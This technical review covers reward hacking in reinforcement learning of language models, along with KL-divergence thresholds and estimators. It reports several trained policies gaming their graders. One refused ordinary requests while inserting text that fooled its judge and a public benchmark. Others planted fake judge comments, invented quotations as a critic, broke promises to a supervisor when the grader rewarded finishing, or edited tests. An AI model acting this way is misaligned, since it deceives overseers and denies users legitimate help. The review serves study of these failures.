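If the policy gains credit for ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject does not count, so the measure is conservative by design.

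| | Medicine, weaker judge | Medicine, stronger judge | Science, weaker judge | Science, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

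The weaker judge wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten before training, but by the end almost two thirds of the new credit it gave was false. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. The false share of new credit in medicine again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

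The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise even if the policy is not getting better at exploiting the judge, because genuine gains stop while false credit continues as before. That probably explains part of the increase in medicine. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and was 0.36 at step 450. HealthBench scores rose similarly, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, and slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Both final scores were still well above the starting ones, so training with the weaker judge had improved the policy before the gains stopped. Scoring every checkpoint with a panel of three frontier models is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

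The study then used language models to describe and sort 53,447 cases of false credit. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In another 35%, the response never made the required statement and the judge inferred it from context. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. The judge's instructions were to give credit only if the response met every part of a criterion.

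The weaker judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the stronger one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A hurried human marker makes the same kinds of mistakes. A policy can exploit them just by mentioning many relevant things vaguely, without writing anything strange. This makes the exploitation harder to notice in a sample of responses than an empty answer or a repeated word.

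*Rubric Dropout (2026)* proposes a simple countermeasure that leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best when a stronger evaluator scored responses on benchmarks unlike the training prompts. The method reduces the reward a model can gain by tailoring responses to particular criteria, but it doesn't add criteria missing from the original rubric.

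### What the rubric leaves out

Perfect marking against the rubric would not have solved the whole problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel mostly preferred the trained policy when using the rubric, but mostly preferred the starting model when judging without it. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel rate both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
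|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly measured whether a response contained something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and this was the only quality that improved. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-checking criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and it made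 more factual claims and more false ones.

This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline disappeared. The comparison without the rubric also probably worked against the trained policy, because the panel had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. But those instructions cannot explain why the trained policy made more false claims, so at least part of the decline seems real.

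A stronger judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Better judges and better rubrics therefore address different parts of the problem, and a developer who improves only the judge will still reward long, padded answers.

### When the policy fools the reference evaluator

A reference evaluator can share the training judge's errors. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found a policy that fooled both.

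Liu and colleagues used a design like that of Gao and colleagues, in which one strong model stands in for true quality. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their stronger training judge. Liu and colleagues used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others were trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning and reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

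Most policies trained with judges that scored directly reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but none of the KL penalties tried prevented it.

When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold-standard scores rose throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct.

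The gold-standard judge's instructions already required very low marks for responses crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote them several times to target this particular trick, without success.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, within a point of OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show whether the trick would work on other companies' models. The policies that began from the other two models also scored lower on the benchmark.

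The reasoning judges may have imitated the gold-standard judge too closely. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold-standard judge's reasoning, policies exploited those judges in the usual way, and the gold-standard scores fell. A judge that learns from another model's reasoning probably picks up some of that model's blind spots, so a policy that learns to exploit them in the trained judge can also exploit them in the gold-standard judge.

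The judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary responses did not reveal that training against them would lead to exploitation. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. The gold-standard judge could detect the exploitation that resulted from training against the direct judge, but not the exploitation that resulted from training against the reasoning judge.

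Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in one policy that had learned to praise itself. Its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, stayed about the same, going from 10.3 before training to 10.5 after. They suspect that the exploit happened to match that judge's preferences.

The usual comparison of proxy and reference scores would have missed Liu and colleagues' refusing policy. Reading a sample of outputs is an easy additional check. Where there is an answer key, evaluators can also compare outputs with it, since persuasive text cannot change the key.

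### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on math problems with known answers. They used the answers to measure accuracy, while the reward came from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge was weaker than the policy would become with training. This setup imitates a future in which people or older models have to supervise more capable ones.

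In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. Reward rose throughout training, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that performs at chance.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.73, and the correlation coefficient between acceptance and correctness is 0.58. If the policy learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The average reward then rises to 0.94, and the coefficient falls to 0.29.

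By 60% of the way through training, almost all of the baseline policy's solutions contained fake comments from the judge or another participant. The judge's written evaluations had also shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500 and become more superficial.

Testing on new problems would not have revealed the exploitation if the same judge had marked them. The gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller with the AI judge than with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes much the same errors from problem to problem, so a trick learned on some problems carries over easily to others, while mathematical skills are more specific.

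One remedy was a debate in which a second copy of the policy, acting as a critic, argued that the policy's solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critique before deciding. If the solver earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. Training improved both roles at once.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate. That matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

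Debate also trained more slowly, at a quarter of the learning rate and with only about half of each batch going to the solver, which may explain some of the delay in exploitation. But debate reached a higher peak, and its accuracy held up long after the point, about 40% of the way through training, when both roles seemed to have largely stopped improving. This suggests that slower training isn't the whole explanation.

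The critic also had to be restricted, because the judge favoured length. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess, which kept the contest balanced. They think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

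More debate helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic, less reliable when the critic went unanswered, and least reliable without a critic. However, with this weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

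### Favouring the grader over users

The critic's standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. Early in training, the critic often conceded that they were correct, but later it rarely did. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever its grader rewards, not just to exploit the errors of one judge.

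*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model is trying to please its grader or help its users. Both aims lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about those preferences. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents stating, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy learned the reverse. If the copies mostly use whichever style they believe the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

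They applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of those three, without the grader, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

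The same method showed that a late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on what the documents said the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

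The trend comes from a single training run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, so the result may not carry over fully to models trained with AI judges. Højmark and colleagues built three models to check the method, and it worked less well for one of them. They had trained that model to please users, but it still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

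They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to exploit one grader seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

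## Step-size thresholds from trust-region methods

Some of the best-known KL thresholds, such as 0.01, come from research on how far a policy can move in one update before training becomes unstable, not from research on reward exploitation. The experiments used simulated robots and video games, where the reward was a formula or the game score. The thresholds limit step KL, the divergence between the policies before and after an update, but not the total distance from the starting model.

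### TRPO's constraint and the bound behind it

A reinforcement learning algorithm collects data with its current policy and uses them to update that policy. The further the new policy moves from the old one, the less useful the old data are for predicting its performance. If a step is too large, the new policy may perform badly, and the next batch of data will come from that bad policy.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on the new policy's performance:

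η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old ‖ new), where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here η is the expected total reward, and L is an estimate of the new policy's reward made from the old policy's data. The maximum is over every situation the policy can face. An action's advantage is how much more reward it earns than the old policy's average in the same situation, and ε is the size of the largest advantage. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If the policy doesn't change, the divergence is zero and both sides equal the old policy's reward. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore earn more than the old one.

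The bound is too cautious to use directly. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 nats subtracts 396 points of reward. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit, δ, on the KL divergence averaged over situations, because enforcing a limit in every situation was impractical. They used the resulting algorithm, TRPO, with δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, on simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots and seven Atari games. On the one task where they could enforce the limit in every situation, learning was somewhat slower but otherwise similar. A related method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards.

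By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.01 nats means the probability of any set of actions changes by an average of at most √(0.01/2), or about 7 percentage points. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses the same inequality to derive a performance bound for TRPO's averaged constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes the result as a worst-case limit on degradation that depends on δ. So the practical algorithm limits how much reward one update can lose but doesn't guarantee a gain, though TRPO usually produced one.

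### A safe step on a flawed reward

The reward in these bounds is whatever the algorithm optimises. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models trained with automatically checkable rewards, and notes that it holds for KL in either direction. Improving a reward for correct answers to mathematical problems is close to real progress, but with a learned grader, the bound covers only the grader's score.

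In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C have starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and grader scores of 1, 1 and 3. If A and B are really worth one point each and C is worthless, an update that raises C's probability to 0.145 and shrinks the other two in proportion increases the expected proxy reward from 1.20 to 1.29 but lowers true quality from 0.90 to 0.855. The step KL is 0.009 nats in the direction TRPO measures, which is within TRPO's limit, so the constraint allows this update even though it moves the policy towards exploiting the grader.

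A smaller δ would only slow this down. It could give a developer more checkpoints to inspect before the damage is serious, but they would still need a separate measure of quality to choose which one to keep.

### Clipping, adaptive penalties and early stopping

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which replaces TRPO's constraint with a simpler rule. PPO divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The objective stops increasing once this ratio rises above 1 + ε for a good action or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one (this ε is a setting, unrelated to the one in TRPO's bound). With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 in one update improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12.

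The next update starts from the new probability, so the limit moves with the policy. If a token starts at 0.1% and each update raises it by the full 20%, it passes 10% after 26 updates. Clipping removes the incentive to go past the limit, but a larger change can still happen because updates for other tokens alter the same weights. In the first update on one robot task, the clipped objective peaked at a step KL of about 0.02 nats, twice TRPO's limit.

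Schulman and colleagues also tested an adaptive penalty on step KL. After each update, the algorithm doubles the penalty coefficient β if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target, and halves it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. They compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores for each task so that 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the best result.

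| Limit on each update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β from 0.3 to 10 | 0.62 to 0.72 |

Having some limit mattered far more than its exact value. Changing the target KL tenfold moved the score by at most 0.06, so even for these robots 0.01 was a reasonable setting rather than a boundary between safe and unsafe updates.

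A third method is early stopping. PPO splits each batch into mini-batches and makes several passes over them, and the policy drifts further from the old one with each pass. *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) skipped the remaining mini-batches once the step KL passed 0.01. This ends only the current update, and training then continues with new data.

The clipping range of 0.2 is also used for language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and *Echo Chamber* (2025) both use it, and so does an example configuration for the TRL training library in Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The settings for reference KL vary much more. *Echo Chamber*, which uses the OpenRLHF library, has a penalty coefficient of 0.001, while Roitman's example starts at 0.05 and adjusts the coefficient to move the KL towards a "target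 KL" of 6.

Roitman's target of 6 and the 0.01 used for early stopping have the same name but apply to different quantities. Roitman's target is for reference KL, and its controller descends from the one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Its controller computes the relative error, (KL − target) / target, and limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2 before adjusting β. At a target of 6, a divergence of 9 gives an error of 0.5, which is reduced to 0.2, so the controller responds no more strongly to 9 than to 7.2.

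Such a controller can also change the reward curve. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive KL penalty in which the reward began to fall midway. The paper attributes the fall to the penalty growing large enough to dominate the reward.

### How small steps add up

For small changes, KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

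where Δ is the change in the model's weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in those weights. TRPO uses this approximation to compute its steps. Because Δ appears twice, KL behaves like the square of a distance. A step of 0.01 nats has a length of 0.1, and one twice as long has a divergence of 0.04 nats.

The total therefore depends on the directions of the steps. If 100 steps of length 0.1 all point the same way, they cover a distance of 10, and the reference KL is about 100 nats. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel, as in a random walk. The expected distance is then about √100 × 0.1 = 1, and the reference KL is about 1 nat. If the steps alternate between two opposite directions, they end where they began.

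| Updates of 0.01 nats each | Reference KL, unrelated directions | Reference KL, one constant direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The larger figures are only illustrative, since the approximation fails over long distances. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers C is ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats from the reference policy and cannot move further by favouring C. The divergence can be much larger for 500-token responses, where 100 nats would be only 0.2 nats per token.

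A recurring error in the grader pushes the policy the same way at every update, so exploitation could raise reference KL quickly while every step stays small. Steadily learning a real skill could do the same. Rapid growth in reference KL relative to step KL is therefore evidence that the updates push in a similar direction, but it doesn't show whether they improve the answers.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) plots both quantities for models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarise Reddit posts. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and others used an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. In the runs with a KL penalty, step KL stayed bounded even when a weaker penalty eventually led to overoptimisation, so an alarm on step KL would have missed those failures.

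In the runs with an entropy bonus, by contrast, step KL grew during training. This might have given a developer some warning, although step KL also grew in runs that seemed well behaved early on. Tighter clipping did not solve the problem. With a clipping range of 0.0001, far below the usual 0.2, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still drifted increasingly and eventually overoptimised. Çağatan and Akgün think the entropy bonus caused this, because unlike a KL penalty it doesn't pull a drifting policy back. They ran each setting only once, so differences between the models could partly be due to chance.

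### Units, length and temperature

TRPO's KL limit of 0.01 applies to a single action, such as one movement of a robot. In a language model, the closest equivalent is a single token. A step KL of 0.01 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats for a 50-token response and 5 nats for a 500-token response, so a threshold needs to specify whether it is per token or per response.

Consider a run with 400-token responses and a step KL of 0.0005 nats per token. Suppose it makes 100 updates in unrelated directions.

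| Quantity | Value | Compared with a common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Step KL per token | 0.0005 | 20 times below 0.01 |
| Step KL per response | 0.2 | 20 times above 0.01 |
| Reference KL per token | 0.05 | 60 times below 3 |
| Reference KL per response | 20 | twice 10 |

The same run passes or fails depending on which row the developer monitors. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), the researchers wanted a particular KL divergence per episode but could set only a fixed penalty per token. Finding settings that produced it took so much compute that they eventually changed the policy's design to control the total divergence directly.

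Response length can also change during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, responses became about 2.8 times as long. If the drift per token had stayed constant, that growth alone would have multiplied the KL per response by about 2.8. The padding would then have shown up in the per-response KL but not in a per-token average. However, per-response KL would also rise if a policy learned to write longer answers because users need them, which is not exploitation.

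Even the number of tokens in a text depends on the model, because models use different tokenisers to split text into tokens. Roitman notes that a year such as "2024" can take between one and four tokens, depending on the tokeniser. The same change to the same text can therefore give different per-token averages for two models.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, also changes the measured divergence, even when the weights stay the same. *Echo Chamber* sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely than they are at the standard temperature of 1. In the three-response example from the first section, where training moved C from 0.1 to 0.4, the divergence at temperature 1 was 0.347 nats. If the responses are single tokens and a developer applies a temperature of 0.7 to both policies, the divergence is 0.675 nats. If the developer samples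 at 0.7 but computes the log-probabilities at 1, the average log-ratio between the policies is 0.398 nats.

### Three estimators of the same divergence

At each token, a program can compute the KL divergence exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary, as defined in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). Most training code saves memory by using only the sampled tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, analyse three common estimators, each a function of δ = π_ref(y) / π(y), the reference probability of a sampled response divided by its current probability:

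k1 = −ln δ

k2 = ½ (ln δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

Their values in the three-response example are as follows.

| Estimator | If the sample is A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.693 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.347 | 0.89 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.961 | 0.456 | 0.42 |
| k3 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.636 | 0.347 | 0.26 |

The average of k1 is correct, but individual samples vary widely and can be negative, which true KL divergence never is. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports k2 for this reason. But k2 is biased, here by 32%, and the bias can be much larger. If every sampled response has a log-ratio of about 10 nats, k1 averages about 10, while k2, applied to whole responses, averages about 50. A KL axis based on k2 is therefore not comparable with one based on k1.

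In this example k3 is clearly the best, with a correct average and the least variation. Liu and colleagues warn that this depends on the two policies being reasonably close. Suppose training has cut a response's probability from 50% to 0.1%. Its δ is 500, so k3 is about 493 whenever that response appears. A batch of 100 samples misses the response about 90% of the time and underestimates the divergence, while a batch that includes it greatly overestimates the divergence. The estimator is therefore least reliable when training has made once-common responses rare, which is when an accurate warning would be most useful.

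A good estimator for monitoring can make a poor penalty, because training follows the penalty's gradient. Liu and colleagues show that when k1 is used directly as a loss, its gradient is zero on average, so it doesn't restrain the policy. PPO avoids this by subtracting k1 from the reward. GRPO uses k3 as a loss, which restrains the policy only weakly when a response has become much more common. If a response's probability has risen a hundredfold, the penalty's gradient should have a weight of ln 100, or 4.6, but k3 gives it a weight of 0.99. Exploiting a grader typically makes some rare responses much more common, so two runs with the same β but different penalties can restrain exploitation to quite different degrees.

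### Rules of thumb for reference KL

Roitman's guide gives 3 to 10 as the "healthy range" for reference KL and recommends a controller target of 4 to 8. These are presumably totals per response, since 6 nats per token would mean the policy was writing text that was extremely unlikely under the reference policy. Roitman warns that too low a penalty coefficient leads to reward exploitation, but gives no experiment comparing quality inside and outside the range.

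The range is also wider than it looks, since in best-of-n terms it runs from the best of about 54 responses to the best of about 60,000. The divergence per token also depends on response length, so a total of 6 nats is 0.12 nats per token in a 50-token summary and 0.012 in a 500-token answer.

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) uses a different rule. Its researchers discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20 because, in their experience, larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This rule has somewhat more evidence because it comes from actual training, but the paper doesn't report how many runs above 20 were good or how many below 20 were bad, so readers can't calculate the rule's false alarms or missed cases.

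Two studies also provide direct evidence against a universal range. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs with an entropy bonus, the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models drifted steadily without immediately collapsing, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised at similar reference KL. With a KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably and its KL stayed low. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the KL at which quality peaks depends on the reward model. A range like 3–10 might be a sensible first setting for a controller on a familiar task, but a reading inside or outside it is weak evidence about whether a policy is exploiting its grader.

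### When the reference policy moves

Reference KL measures total distance only if the reference policy stays fixed, and several methods move it during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) adds reference updates to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two similar methods. DPO trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper's "hard" update replaces the reference policy with the current one at fixed intervals. Its "soft" update blends the current policy's weights into the reference policy at every step.

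A hard update resets the measured KL to zero. If a run resets three times, each time the KL reaches 4 nats, its KL curve never rises above 4. Under the quadratic approximation, the policy could by then be about 12 nats from the original model if it moved in unrelated directions before each reset, or 36 if it moved in the same direction every time.

The three-response example shows how misleading the curve can become. Suppose the developer sets β to 1, trains the policy to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, makes that policy the new reference, and repeats.

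| Round | Probability of C | KL from the latest reference policy | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |

The measured KL falls each round, as if the policy were stabilizing, even as it comes to put almost all its probability on a response that may be nonsense.

In this idealised process, i rounds at coefficient β lead to the same policy as one round at β/i from the original model. In theory, then, resetting is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Real runs don't reach the exact solution, and the path they take seems to affect the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i. The schedule did better than a fixed β, but resets did better than both.

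When Gorbatovski and colleagues separately measured KL from the original model, ordinary DPO lost quality at large divergences, while the versions with a moving reference policy scored higher at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, hard updates raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on a general benchmark from 15.9% to 27.7%. GPT-4 models judged all these comparisons, so some of the gain could reflect the judges' preferences. Still, a developer who had applied the KL limit that was safe for ordinary DPO would probably have stopped these runs too early.

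He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine step KL and reference KL in one penalty. They give a weight of α to the divergence from the original policy π₀ and 1 − α to the divergence from the current policy π_t. This is equivalent to one penalty for moving away from a blended reference policy proportional to

π₀^α · π_t^(1−α)

which shifts as π_t changes. They argue that standard PPO keeps the policy close to both π₀ and π_t at once, and that the region close to both shrinks as training goes on. On a helpfulness task, a judge model preferred standard PPO's responses to the starting model's 81% of the time, compared with 88% and 90% for two versions with the combined penalty.

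Unlike a full reset, the blend keeps some pull towards the original model. If every round reached its exact solution and the rewards stayed the same, the policy would settle where an ordinary penalty with coefficient αβ would put it. With α = 0.1, that is a tenth of the nominal strength. The penalty's own KL value would not show how far the policy has moved from the original model, because it measures distance from the blend. A developer has to measure that divergence separately, using a saved copy of the original, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did.

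## True quality as a function of distance from the reference policy

For a given grader and training method, true quality often rises smoothly with KL divergence from the reference policy, peaks and then falls. The peak can be at a very different KL for another grader or method, so a developer can't rely on one fixed KL to decide when to stop training without checking any answers.

In an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and optimised them to different degrees against a reward model. Human raters liked the summaries more as optimisation increased, but past a certain point they liked them less. Later studies mostly replace the human raters with a reference evaluator.

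### Two laws

Gao and colleagues ran the founding study of this kind, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the evaluator and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, that answered a broad range of instructions. The evaluator labelled pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response always counted as the preferred one. The researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 of these comparisons and tested it on another 10,000. They then optimised against each proxy with both best-of-n sampling and PPO, and used no KL penalty in the main PPO runs.

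*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reuses this design and explains why the evaluator is usually much larger than the proxies. The difference in size imitates the way human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture.

Because KL behaves like the square of a distance, Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL. They set the evaluator's average score for the starting policy to zero and used the standard deviation of its scores as the unit. The average score R then followed one law for each method:

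best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both laws, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies. This β is fitted to the curve and is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues chose these laws empirically, after trying several forms. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either predicted scores much less well at large distances or needed an extra coefficient. The best-of-n law has stronger support because they chose it using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted new scores well for up to 60,000. They found no equally good formula for the proxy reward, the score a developer can see during training.

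### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n law can be written as αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

d = α / (2β)

so the peak is at a KL of α²/(4β²), and the score there is α²/(4β). (A caption in Gao and colleagues' paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a score of 0.8.

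For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The score at the peak is β times the distance d at which the peak occurs. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 0.90 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence (d²) of about 20 nats.

| Reference KL | d | Best-of-n score (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning score (α = 0.5, β = 0.2) |
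|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −0.42 | 0.90 |

At 16 nats, best-of-n has lost all its gain, while reinforcement learning is still just short of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero gain only at about 148 nats. These coefficients are only illustrative, but the two laws give curves of these shapes whenever α and β are positive.

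### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so its KL depends on the selection alone. Suppose each response has a percentile u, from 0 to 1, according to its proxy reward. A single random response is equally likely to have any percentile, but the winner among n responses has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives Gao and colleagues' formula,

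KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-16 sampling, for example, has a KL of 1.8 nats. Each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats, so best-of-n sampling can't reach large divergences in practice. Reaching the peak at 4 nats in the example above takes about 147 responses, but reaching 16 nats would take about 24 million.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers had assumed it was exact. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many responses the developer draws, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses.

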